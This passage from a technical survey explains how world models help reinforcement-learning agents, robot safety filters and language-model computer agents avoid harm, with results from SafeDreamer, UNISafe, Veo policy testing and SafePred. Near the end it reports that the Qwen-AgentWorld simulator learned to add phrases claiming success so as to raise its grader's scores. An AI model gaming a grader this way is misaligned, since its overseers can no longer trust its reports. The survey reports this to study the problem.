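3. **Apply the limit.** It scales up the predicted cost of each rollout to the length of an episode and compares the result with a limit. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the limit is 2, a 15-step plan passes only if its predicted cost is below 0.03.
4. **Choose.** If enough plans pass, the agent ranks them by reward. If too few pass, it ranks all the plans by cost and favours the least harmful. It then samples new plans similar to the best ones, for six rounds in all.
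5. **Act.** It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens and plans again.

The cost predictor gives small positive numbers even in perfectly safe situations. Huang and colleagues explain that every plan might therefore exceed a limit of zero, making the agent too cautious to learn. When every plan really is dangerous, the agent still picks one in step 4. On the slippery tile by the stairs, for example, it would pick the plan that leads to the least harmful fall.

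A danger more than 15 steps away can escape the check in step 3. A second version therefore ranks the plans that pass by

reward − λ × cost,

where the cost includes the critic's long-range estimate. The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which acts as an adjustable price on harm. Suppose one plan promises a reward of 10 with a cost of 4, and another promises a reward of 7 with a cost of 1. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 8 and 6.5, so the agent takes the more harmful plan. At λ = 2 they are 2 and 5, and it takes the safer one. The agent raises λ when its real episodes cost more than the limit and lowers it when they cost less, so the designer has to choose an acceptable amount of harm but not a price. In this version λ starts at zero, and only real harm can raise it.

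Running thousands of rollouts before each action is slow. A third version uses a similar penalty to train a policy in 15-step rollouts, and the policy then acts without planning.

Huang and colleagues compared the agents on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which the agents learned from camera images. After 2 million steps, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent that also combines a world model with a penalty for harm, and it scored 94.3% lower on the benchmark's measure of harm. The researchers also tested this version on two racing games.

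| Test | Agent | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, with a cost of 1 for each step in which a wheel skids | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| Formula One circuit with barriers | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.4 |
| Formula One circuit with barriers | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

In car racing, SafeDreamer needed only about 200,000 steps to bring its cost close to zero, and it gave up almost no reward. On the Formula One circuit, it took 1.5 million steps and gave up about a fifth of the reward. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, after 4 million steps, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests with an average cost of 2.2. A standard agent with a fixed penalty for harm arrived 72% of the time with an average cost of 14.1. SafeDreamer had learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense. But it was trained and tested on the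 same stretch of road, and a cost of 2.2 still means it spent about two steps per trip in a collision or off the road.

DreamerV3 receives no information about cost, so the racing results mainly show how much harm an agent causes when it isn't trained to avoid it. LAMBDA is harder to beat, and the comparison with it is more informative. However, Huang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves and lowered the cost limit for LAMBDA and several others from the usual 25 to 2. Using the same limit for every agent is fair, but the rival methods' other settings may be better suited to the looser limit.

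Two of their smaller experiments help explain why the method works. In one, Huang and colleagues gave a planner the benchmark's own simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions were exact. The planner still struggled to stay safe among the moving gremlins in Button. They attribute this to its short horizon, since it looked 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate later costs. In the other, they stopped training SafeDreamer's world model to redraw what the robot sees. Reward then improved more slowly, and cost did not fall at all. They tested this on only one task, but the result supports the earlier worry about models like MuZero's that don't redraw the scene.

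### Penalties, filters and subgoals

Thomas and colleagues measured how many accidents an agent has before reaching a given level of skill, which is what the owner of a real robot would most want to know. They used four simulated walkers: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The agents earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground.

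Some of these tasks normally give a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it so that the reward would not already include the safety goal. Their agent practised in ten-step rollouts with a large penalty for falling, which is the penalty used in the guarantee described earlier. They compared the agent with four safety methods that have no world model and with MBPO, the same kind of agent without the penalty.

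The agent matched or beat the four methods without a world model and had only "a fraction of the violations", although the paper shows the counts as curves and gives no totals. MBPO learned just as quickly but fell more often. Its world model could have predicted the falls, but its training gave it no reason to avoid them. When the researchers raised the penalty, the agent fell less and learned more slowly.

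Because the engineer specifies which states are harmful, the agent doesn't have to fall to learn that falling is bad, but it still needs enough experience near a fall for its model to predict one.

A world model can also serve as a safety filter during training. He, León and Belardinelli (2021) introduced *latent shielding*, which checks each proposed action with rollouts in a Dreamer-style model. They reported that agents with the filter followed their safety rules better. Such a filter is of little use early in training, because the model has been trained on too few violations to predict new ones.

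*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues) trains two policies in the same world model. The control policy is trained to maximize reward. The safe policy is trained to keep safety cost low while otherwise imitating the control policy, and it learns the imitation from a network trained to tell the two policies' actions apart. Before each action, the agent simulates the control policy in the world model and adds up the predicted cost. If the total exceeds a set limit, the safe policy chooses the action instead.

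The agent checks only where the control policy would lead, not whether the safe policy can still prevent the harm. If the warning comes when the robot is already sliding, switching to the safe policy makes no difference. The filter in RECREG does run a rollout of its backup policy to check whether it can still prevent the harm.

Oseni and colleagues tested the agent only on Circle tasks, with two kinds of robot. They trained it for 1 million steps and the baselines for 10 million. They report almost no safety violations and that the agent outperformed the baselines with as little as a twentieth of the steps. But none of the baselines had a world model, so the comparison doesn't show whether two policies work better than SafeDreamer's single one. World models generally reduce the number of real steps an agent needs, which may account for most of the advantage.

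All these agents look only a short way ahead, so long tasks are difficult for them. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) divides a long trip into short ones. A high-level policy picks a nearby subgoal, and a low-level policy moves toward it. A cost model estimates whether each subgoal is safe, and rollouts check the movement toward it, since a robot can crash on the way to a safe subgoal.

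Safe subgoals were not enough, because the high-level policy sometimes chose a safe place behind an obstacle and left the low-level policy to find a long way round. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the total cost of pursuing each subgoal, with a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the estimate exceeds the limit. They also found that adding up predicted cost over a whole rollout made training unstable, so the agent instead checks one randomly chosen step of each rollout and covers all the steps over many rollouts.

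They report that their agent succeeded more often than earlier methods on long navigation and manipulation tasks and consistently stayed within its cost limit. They say SafeDreamer performs best on short tasks but existing methods break down on long ones. As with SafeDreamer's own results, the developers of the winning method made the comparison.

### Learning from recorded collisions

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A simulated arm must move objects without touching obstacles. The world model generates video of what the arm's camera would show, eight steps at a time. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of a collision at each step.

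The policy then practises entirely inside the world model. From the same starting scene, it makes 16 attempts, and training reinforces those that did better than the group's average. A Lagrange multiplier η sets how much predicted collisions count against an attempt. After each group, the update is

η ← max(0, η + 0.05 × (average predicted cost − 0.2)).

Unlike SafeDreamer's multiplier, which responds to real harm, this one responds only to predicted harm. It can therefore rise before any real harm occurs, but it won't rise for a type of collision that the collision predictor misses. The limit of 0.2 is also loose enough to allow some attempts with certain contact. An attempt's score is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, so an attempt with certain contact in three steps and none in the others scores 3/16, or 0.19, and passes.

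The benchmark places obstacles either close to the target object or farther away along the arm's path, and the policy practised only with the close ones. On those tasks, its rate of collision-free success was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the strongest of six baselines. The baselines included a geometry-based action filter, a safety method without a world model, and two world-model methods that optimise only for task success. All the methods started from the same policy, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations, so the gain is more likely to come from the method than from a better starting point.

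### Asking people about accidents that have not happened

In most of these experiments, the simulator gives the agent a penalty signal whenever something goes wrong. A real environment, such as an office building, provides no such signal. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) suggested that people could supply it by judging simulated events in a world model. Their method, ReQueST, starts with a model learned from earlier data, searches it for informative rollouts, and shows them to a person, who scores them. A reward network learns to predict the scores, and the agent uses the network to choose its actions.

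The program looks for rollouts that the network rates very highly or very badly, rollouts that several copies of the network rate differently, and rollouts unlike any the person has judged before. The highly rated ones are useful because they show what the agent would do if the network were wrong. If the delivery robot's network gives its highest rating to the fastest route down, which is over the top step, the engineer sees this in a rollout and marks it as a disaster before the real robot tries it.

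Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, using programs that gave correct answers instead of human judges. The reward networks learned to detect unsafe states and worked better in new starting conditions than those from earlier methods. These experiments did not test whether people could make sense of the rollouts. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used human contractors throughout. The contractors first explored a three-dimensional world safely to provide data for the world model, and people then judged its rollouts. The agent trained this way, which had to collect objects, behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

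This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that an agent can learn about a danger without first suffering it. Its main weakness is that a world model trained only on careful driving may predict more floor beyond the top step, and an engineer who saw only that prediction might call it safe. But people can also object to an earlier part of the rollout, where the robot drives fast toward the edge, and the model can predict that part from ordinary driving data alone. People help less with hazards they can't see, such as a film of water on the tiles.

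### How much harm the agents needed

All of these methods except ReQueST need examples of harm or a rule that identifies it. They differ in where the examples come from, and few of the papers give exact figures for the harm involved.

| Method | How the agent learns what is harmful | Harm while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Szlak and Shamir | Its own bad outcomes | No count over 50,000 episodes |
| Sur and colleagues | Its own lost battles | No count over 2 million steps per task |
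| Huang and colleagues | Its own collisions | Curves of cost during training, without totals |
| Thomas and colleagues | A rule written by an engineer | Curves of total violations, without exact figures |
| Oseni and colleagues | Its own steps outside the boundary | Curves of cost over 1 million steps |
| Gorbov and colleagues | Its own unsafe states | No count for the 30,000 random steps at the start |
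| *SafeDojo* | Recorded collisions in a simulator | 750 runs with a collision for each of four sets of tasks, and no new ones during practice |

Agents that learn from their own accidents are most dangerous at the start of training. SafeDreamer fills its initial memory with the results of random actions. Gorbov and colleagues let their agent take 30,000 random steps before they train its world model or cost model. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that is 50 minutes of random driving. This does no damage in a simulator, but a real robot on the landing would be very unlikely to last five minutes.

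Examples of harm also tend to be scarce, and a predictor that learns mostly from safe steps can be right nearly all the time by never predicting harm. Gorbov and colleagues counter this by keeping equal numbers of safe and unsafe states in the cost model's buffer, and *SafeDojo* does so with recorded runs, half of which contain a collision. Huang and colleagues found that giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor could help reduce cost. All these remedies require some harmful examples to begin with. In 30,000 random steps, a hazard that occurs once per 1,000 steps will appear about 30 times, but one that occurs once per million steps has a 97% chance of not appearing at all.

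Simulated collisions cause no real damage, so a developer can record as many as the predictor needs. For a robot arm, *SafeDojo* used only simulated collisions and added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task from the physical robot. This is a sensible way to avoid breaking things, as long as the simulated collisions resemble the ones the robot will face. The developer still has to think of each hazard and include it in the simulator.

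The benchmarks rarely test whether an agent can foresee a kind of harm that is new to it. A SafeDreamer agent that finishes training with almost no safety violations has learned to avoid vases and gremlins after colliding with them many times. The second level of the benchmark in *SafeDojo* is a somewhat harder test, because it places obstacles where the policy never practised avoiding them. On that level, the method performed only about as well as the strongest baseline without a world model.

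## Experiments with physical robots

A physical robot can collect an example of harm only by spilling or breaking something real. Researchers therefore test safety on physical robots with mild hazards, such as spilled sweets and falling blocks, and run far fewer trials than a simulator allows. They have tried two designs. In one, a world model checks each action just before the robot takes it. In the other, developers run a finished policy inside a generated world to look for dangerous behaviour before they release the policy.

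### A filter that learns what a spill looks like

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles. Engineers often define robot safety as avoiding collisions, which they can specify as a minimum distance. Specifying every arrangement of bag, gripper and sweets that leads to a spill is much harder, although anyone can recognise a spill. The *latent safety filter* therefore learns from camera images. It is called "latent" because it works with the compact codes that a world model computes from those images.

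1. **Learn a world model.** From recordings of the arm's movements, the model learns to predict how an action will change the code.
2. **Label failures.** People mark the images in which sweets have visibly spilled. From these labels, a small network learns to give each code z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a spill and positive otherwise.
3. **Find the states that are already lost.** The program applies reachability analysis, the backward search for states from which harm is unavoidable, inside the world model. This gives each code a value V(z), which is negative if every course of action ends in a spill.
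4. **Check each action.** Before the arm moves, the model predicts the next code. If its value is above a small safety margin, the action goes ahead.
5. **Override.** Otherwise the arm takes the action that leads to the highest value.

The value in step 3 satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum runs over the available actions and z′ is the code that each one leads to. Suppose the arm has just jerked the bag upward by its closed end. The sweets are still inside, so ℓ is 0.6, but they are sliding out and every action now leads to a spill with a value of −0.8. The value of this state is the smaller number, −0.8. One step earlier, the arm could either jerk the bag, which leads to −0.8, or hold it still, which leads to 0.5. If ℓ was 0.7 at that point, the value was 0.5, so the spill was still avoidable. The filter would have blocked the jerk and allowed the arm to hold still.

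There are too many codes to list, so Nakamura and colleagues train neural networks on rollouts of the world model to approximate V and the best action. Most of the computation happens before the robot starts work. The filter then predicts a single step and looks up its value, which it can do 15 times a second, whereas SafeDreamer's planner simulates hundreds of 15-step plans before each action.

The method was first tested in simulations, including one where the right answer could be computed. In that simulation, a car moving at constant speed had to steer around an obstacle. The filter's backup policy kept the car safe for 240 of the 250 starting points where a perfect driver could stay safe. A version that knew the car's exact position and laws of motion did so for 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified a crash as unavoidable if only a right turn could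 prevent it. In this case, the missing data made the filter too cautious because it left out a way to escape.

In another simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one example, the filter classed the situation as lost at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. They had fallen completely by step 28. Over 50 trials, a red block fell 20% of the time with the filter, compared with 36% without it.

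### Lifting the bag

For the physical robot, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 sequences of movement. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. In another 150 it picked up the bag without spilling anything, and in the last 150 it spilled sweets on the table.

They then used the filter with two policies, each trained on 100 human demonstrations. The careful policy had learned to grasp the bag around the middle, and the careless one to lift it by the closed end. In the careless policy's demonstrations, the researchers had secretly sealed the opening so that nothing could fall out. The policy had therefore learned from records of a dangerous action without its usual result, like the log of the delivery robot that slipped but still delivered its parcel.

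The researchers ran each policy 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it. They counted only runs in which the arm grasped the bag, and scored a run as a failure if even one sweet fell.

| Policy | Filter | Runs with a spill | How much spilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | No | 11 of 15 | Often about 85% of the bag |
| Careless | Yes | 4 of 15 | One sweet in three runs, 24% of the bag in the other |
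| Careful | No | 1 of 15 | One sweet |
| Careful | Yes | 1 of 15 | One sweet |

The filter cut the careless policy's spill rate from about 73% to about 27%, and most of the remaining spills were tiny. It left the careful policy's results unchanged, so it did not reduce spills by stopping the arm from working. If the filter had no effect, a difference as large as 11 spills versus 4 would occur about 3% of the time. But with only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

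The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp pull on the bag's closed end, slowed a side-to-side swing to a safe speed, and did not intervene when the person held the bag by its open end. Nakamura and colleagues describe these trials but give no counts.

The model learned from recordings that included 150 deliberate spills, and computing the filter then required no more. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a filter protects only against outcomes its world model can predict. Sweets are cheap enough to spill 150 times, but the owner of the delivery robot could not let it fall down the staircase 150 times to collect the same kind of data.

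### A bag that behaves differently

The researchers tested the filter in unfamiliar conditions by replaying a recorded movement known to cause a spill and letting the filter intervene. The filter had learned from red Skittles bags on a wooden table, but it also prevented spills with green and purple bags, and with a red bag on a black cloth.

The filter failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery than the Skittles bag and whose contents weigh a different amount. With the Classic bag, the filter began to override the movement before anything fell out, but too late to prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network, trained on many other pictures, recognised the M&M's as a similar bag of sweets, while the world model had been trained only on how a Skittles bag moves.

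A filter that relies on images can flag a large change in a bag's colour, which has no effect on how the bag moves, and miss a slight change in stiffness that can make every prediction wrong. For the delivery robot, carpet in a new colour might be harmless and a thin film of water dangerous.

### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tried to make the filter stop when its world model can't predict a situation reliably. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car and a model whose training data left out one of two danger zones. The model can only predict places like those in its data, so when it simulates driving into the missing zone, the car suddenly jumps to a safe place and the filter approves the route.

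Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would not help, since the imaginary safe place looks perfectly familiar. Their method, UNISafe, instead checks whether the model has a sound basis for predicting the step that led there. It trains several networks to predict the next code from the current code and action, and measures how much their predictions differ:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

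H is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose two networks predict whether a tower of blocks will fall. If both predict a 50% chance, they both treat the result as random, and u is zero because their predictions match. If one predicts a 100% chance and the other 0%, each prediction has zero entropy but their average is 50%, so u is about 0.69. More data could reduce the uncertainty in the second case but not in the first, so only the second is a sign of model uncertainty.

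UNISafe treats a step as a failure if it leads to a visible failure or if u exceeds a threshold. It then runs the same backward search, which also identifies states from which the robot can't avoid entering unfamiliar situations. Unlike Dyna-Q+, UNISafe steers the robot away from actions whose results are uncertain.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

The filter blocks ordinary movements if the threshold is too low and lets dangerous ones through if it is too high. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using *conformal prediction*, a method that uses held-out examples to find a limit that new examples of the same kind will rarely exceed.

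They set aside some recorded movement sequences before training and give each one a score. The score is a level of uncertainty that all but a chosen small fraction of its steps stay below, so that a few noisy steps don't matter. They then arrange the N scores in order and use as the threshold the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉,

counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 sequences and α = 0.05, k is 95. If a new sequence comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of exceeding it is at most 5%. This holds however inaccurate the networks are.

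The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not missed hazards. To limit those in the same way, the researchers would need a representative sample of unfamiliar dangers, which by definition they don't have. The filter misses a hazard if all the networks make the same mistake, as they may about a wet landing if they were all trained on data from the same dry summer. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong even for familiar steps. They say their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps, not the safety of the whole system.

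### Whether uncertainty reveals unseen dangers

Seo and colleagues measured how often the filter missed unsafe states in a simulation where they knew which states were unsafe. A car learned from 1,000 drives that never entered a dangerous area. With the calibrated threshold, the filter identified 95% of the unsafe states and passed 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter identified to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share only to 96% and reduced the share of safe states that passed to 85%.

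These results are impressive for a danger that appeared nowhere in the data. However, the test was favourable because the dangerous places were also the unfamiliar ones, which is often not true in a real building.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran the simulation from 1,000 starting positions with different filters.

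| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only, as in Nakamura and colleagues | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty only, with no examples of failure | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures and had the highest success rate, but it replaced more than a third of the arm's actions. The last version failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, because it also avoided actions whose results are random.

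The filter that learned only from successful attempts did about as well as the one that had examples of failure but ignored uncertainty. This is encouraging for hazards that are too dangerous to record, but the arm still failed 28% of the time, which is too often to be safe.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a physical robot using the game of Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. A tower can fall in many more ways than anyone can record. The world model learned from 720 sequences, of which 480 were successful, 90 ended in failure and 150 were random movements that did not touch the tower. When a person steered the arm, UNISafe allowed the delicate tilting and pulling needed to free a block but corrected erratic movements. The earlier filter let some erratic movements through, and the tower fell.

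The researchers also replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse, with each filter in turn. The tower fell less often with UNISafe. Since all 50 movements were dangerous, this directly tests how often a filter misses a hazard, but not how often it intervenes unnecessarily. Unlike a person or a policy, a replayed movement also can't adapt after the filter changes the arm's position.

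Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. A child running out of a lift would violate the second assumption.

### Planning with room for error

In *Pixels to Proofs* (June 2026), Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues use conformal prediction in a planner that chooses its own actions, rather than to filter another policy's actions. The planner leaves enough room for its world model's errors.

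The planner compares predictions with held-out recordings and uses conformal prediction to set a likely limit on the error in one step. It surrounds each planned path with a *tube*, the set of states the robot could reach if every error stayed within that limit. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube avoids harmful states and stays within the range of familiar data. Because the planner can correct its course along the way, the tube need not widen as quickly as it would if errors simply added up.

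If the designer accepts a total risk of δ over T steps, each step is allowed a risk of δ/T. A theorem then guarantees that the robot stays inside the tube throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. The main condition is that prediction errors during use resemble those in the recordings. A second conformal threshold, with its own error rate, makes the network that recognises harmful states more cautious.

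Nath and colleagues compared the planner with the latent safety filter on three simulated tasks, each with 35 random combinations of start and goal.

| Safety rule | *Pixels to Proofs* | Latent safety filter | No safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a joint out of a forbidden range of angles | 100% of runs safe | 100% | 0% |
| Keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Lift a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 37% | 54% |

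The planner did much better on two of the three tasks. On the rope task, the filter was less safe than using no safety rule, so overriding actions based on bad predictions can be worse than not intervening. Nath and colleagues adapted the filter to these tasks themselves, and its developers might have obtained better results. Even with 35 safe runs out of 35, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 8%.

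The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the rope result suggests. The allowed error rate for predictions in that task was 0.4, so the guaranteed chance of staying inside the tube is at most 60%. The planner also needed 0.65 seconds to choose each action, in a task whose training data contained 20 actions a second. Unlike a simulation, which can be paused, a real rope or sliding robot keeps moving during that delay.

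Nath and colleagues tested their planner on two physical robot arms, but without its tubes or safety rules. The arms stretched a rope to match a goal picture and, in another trial, moved it forward. This shows that the world model is accurate enough to control a real rope, but all the evidence that the method prevents harm comes from simulation.

### Testing policies in generated video

In the second design, researchers test the policy before deploying it. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, turned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 into a test environment for robots. A later section covers Wayve, a self-driving company that similarly tests driving in generated scenes.

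After further training on recordings of robots, Veo could predict future camera images from a current image and a sequence of arm positions. In a test, the policy receives the images and a written instruction and chooses its movements. Veo generates what the robot's four cameras would then show, and the policy responds to those images. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

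The researchers tested eight versions of a vision-language-action policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. They then ran the same tests on physical robots. They carried out more than 1,600 real trials, including those with altered scenes, which is far more than in the experiments with sweets and blocks.

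In ordinary scenes, Veo ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. A developer could use the simulator to choose the better of two policies, but not to find out how often either would fail in a real kitchen.

### Changing the scene

Choromanski and colleagues then used an image editor to change the scenes in four ways. They placed a coloured cloth in the background, added a small or a large soft toy as a distraction, or replaced the object the robot had to move. They built matching scenes with real cloths, toys and objects to check the predictions.

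For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, Veo correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance most, a new background less, and the toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. This is encouraging but rests on very few points. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

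They also measured the size of the simulator's ranking errors. For each item, they took the largest real difference between it and any other item that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaged these differences. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the simulator reverses the first two. The largest differences are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, which average to about 7 points, or 0.07. For the four kinds of change, the average was 0.06, so any ranking mistakes involved small differences.

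The videos also helped explain failures. When the researchers told the policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which was more familiar. A success rate alone would not have revealed this mistake, which could be serious if the familiar object were a knife.

### A hand and a pair of scissors

To look for hazards, the researchers generated scenes containing something dangerous, each paired with an ambiguous instruction. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, to keep only the pairs in which the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a simple check could reject those without a simulation.

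In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was to grab the block quickly. In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. In another scene, scissors lay on an open laptop and the instruction was to close the laptop. In that video, the robot closed the lid on the scissors, which could break the screen. When the researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, the physical robot did the same things.

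The simulator therefore revealed real dangers before anyone was hurt. The researchers could look for this behaviour without knowing that it would occur, but they chose what kinds of danger to put in the scenes.

Two confirmed examples don't show how reliable the method is. The study doesn't report how often the simulated robot does something dangerous that the real one would not do (a *false alarm*), or how often it behaves safely when the real one would not (a *miss*). Suppose developers generate 200 scenes and see dangerous behaviour in 20. They could count the false alarms by rebuilding those 20 with props. To estimate misses, they would also have to rebuild some of the 180 scenes that looked safe. If they picked 60 of these at random and the real robot behaved safely in all of them, they could be 95% confident that it would behave dangerously in fewer than about 5% of the 180.

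Both kinds of error are likely, for several reasons. Veo sometimes invents objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. It has particular trouble simulating contact between the robot and small objects, and many injuries and breakages happen during such contact. Underestimating success rates could also hide hazards. If the simulated robot fails to pick up a knife that the real robot would pick up, the video won't show where the real robot would have carried it.

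An eight-second video is also too short to show some dangers. Choromanski and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not leave plastic on a stove. The video may end long before the plastic melts, so the person scoring it has to recognise the danger from the robot's action alone.

People score the videos fairly well but slowly, so the researchers plan to use vision-language models instead, which would let developers test many more scenes. However, the policies being tested are also built on a vision-language model, so a related model scoring the videos may overlook the same hazards as the policies, such as a pair of scissors.

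## Language-model agents that predict the effects of an action first

A language model can act as a world model for a computer by predicting its responses in text, much as a video generator can predict what a robot's cameras would show. Language models learn to predict how text continues. Given a web page, a list of files or a program's output, followed by a proposed click or command, the model can predict what the computer would display next without carrying out the action.

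Many agents that now operate computers are built on language models. They send emails, edit files and buy things, and some of these actions can't be undone.

### An agent about to delete the robot's logs

Suppose the office with the delivery robot asks a software agent to free 50 gigabytes on its server. The agent finds a 60-gigabyte folder named "robot_old" and proposes a command to delete it permanently. In the design from *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a second language model checks the command before it runs. The check would go roughly as follows.

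1. **Gather the facts.** The checking model receives the task, the current screen, the proposed action, the agent's plan and latest steps, and a list of safety rules.
2. **Predict the immediate result.** The folder will disappear without going to the bin, and 60 gigabytes will become free.
3. **Predict the later effects.** The model's instructions tell it to look for irreversible changes, such as deleted files. A few steps ago the agent opened a report showing that backups of this folder have been failing since March. The model therefore predicts that nobody will be able to recover the logs, which include the record of the robot's slip beside the stairs.
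4. **Compare with the rules.** One rule forbids destroying the only copy of any data without the user's consent.
5. **Respond.** The program holds the command back and gives the agent an explanation and a suggested alternative. The agent changes its plan and asks the user where to move the logs.

The model predicts the later effects in a single summary. Chen and colleagues decided against simulating each future screen because they consider long rollouts unreliable when pages keep changing.

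The warning depends on the backup report. If the agent had never opened it, the model would probably predict that the logs were safe, because most offices back up their servers. In that case the agent would do better to check the backups than to simulate the deletion more carefully.

### How accurate the predictions are

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models predict the next state exactly. The text environments included household chores (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld), puzzles (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). Some models received only instructions and three examples. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on tens of thousands of recorded attempts.

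They then let agents attempt tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator and replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column of the table shows the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' usual success rate, averaged over seven agents.

| Environment | Best model with three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Success of replayed plans, relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
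| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The simulator was less accurate in TextWorld than in WebShop, yet plans made with it carried over to the real environment much better in TextWorld. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so many of the predictions scored as wrong probably had the right content. In WebShop, the simulator has to invent search results, and a plan to buy an invented product fails. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

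The simulator also did worse with weaker agents. It had learned from GPT-4o's attempts, and weaker agents do things that GPT-4o rarely does. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in the shop was only 0.16. In a smaller experiment in SciWorld, training the simulator on attempts by four agents instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. This matters for safety because a simulator trained mainly on competent behaviour will have had few examples of the blunders it is supposed to warn about.

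Accuracy figures also vary widely between studies. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that training raised a model's accuracy in ALFWorld from 16.8% to 76.2%. Both figures are well below the corresponding ones from Li and colleagues for the same game. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), notes that models have particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes the environment makes by itself. An example of such a change would be a nightly program copying the server's deletions to the backup disk. The survey adds that models predict single steps on a computer much better than they plan whole procedures.

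Real computers are harder to simulate than text games. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a model trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with command lines, software tools, search engines, websites, phones and desktops. On the team's own benchmark, it scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It did best on software engineering (68.5) and worst on web search (37.8), where every model scored poorly.

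Another language model produced these scores by comparing each prediction with the real output and rating its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, so they are not percentages of correct predictions. Factual accuracy scored lowest. The scoring also accepts any plausible guess about information unavailable to the simulator, such as the contents of files that existed before the session began. That is reasonable for a practice environment, but in the case of the logs, the folder's contents determine whether deleting it does any harm.

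During training, the Qwen Team's model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, because they raised its scores from the model that graded it. The team countered this with stricter matching and some automatic checks that such phrases could not affect. A simulator that still added them would be dangerous as a safety check, since it would tend to predict that a deletion had gone well.

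### Looking ahead to do a task better

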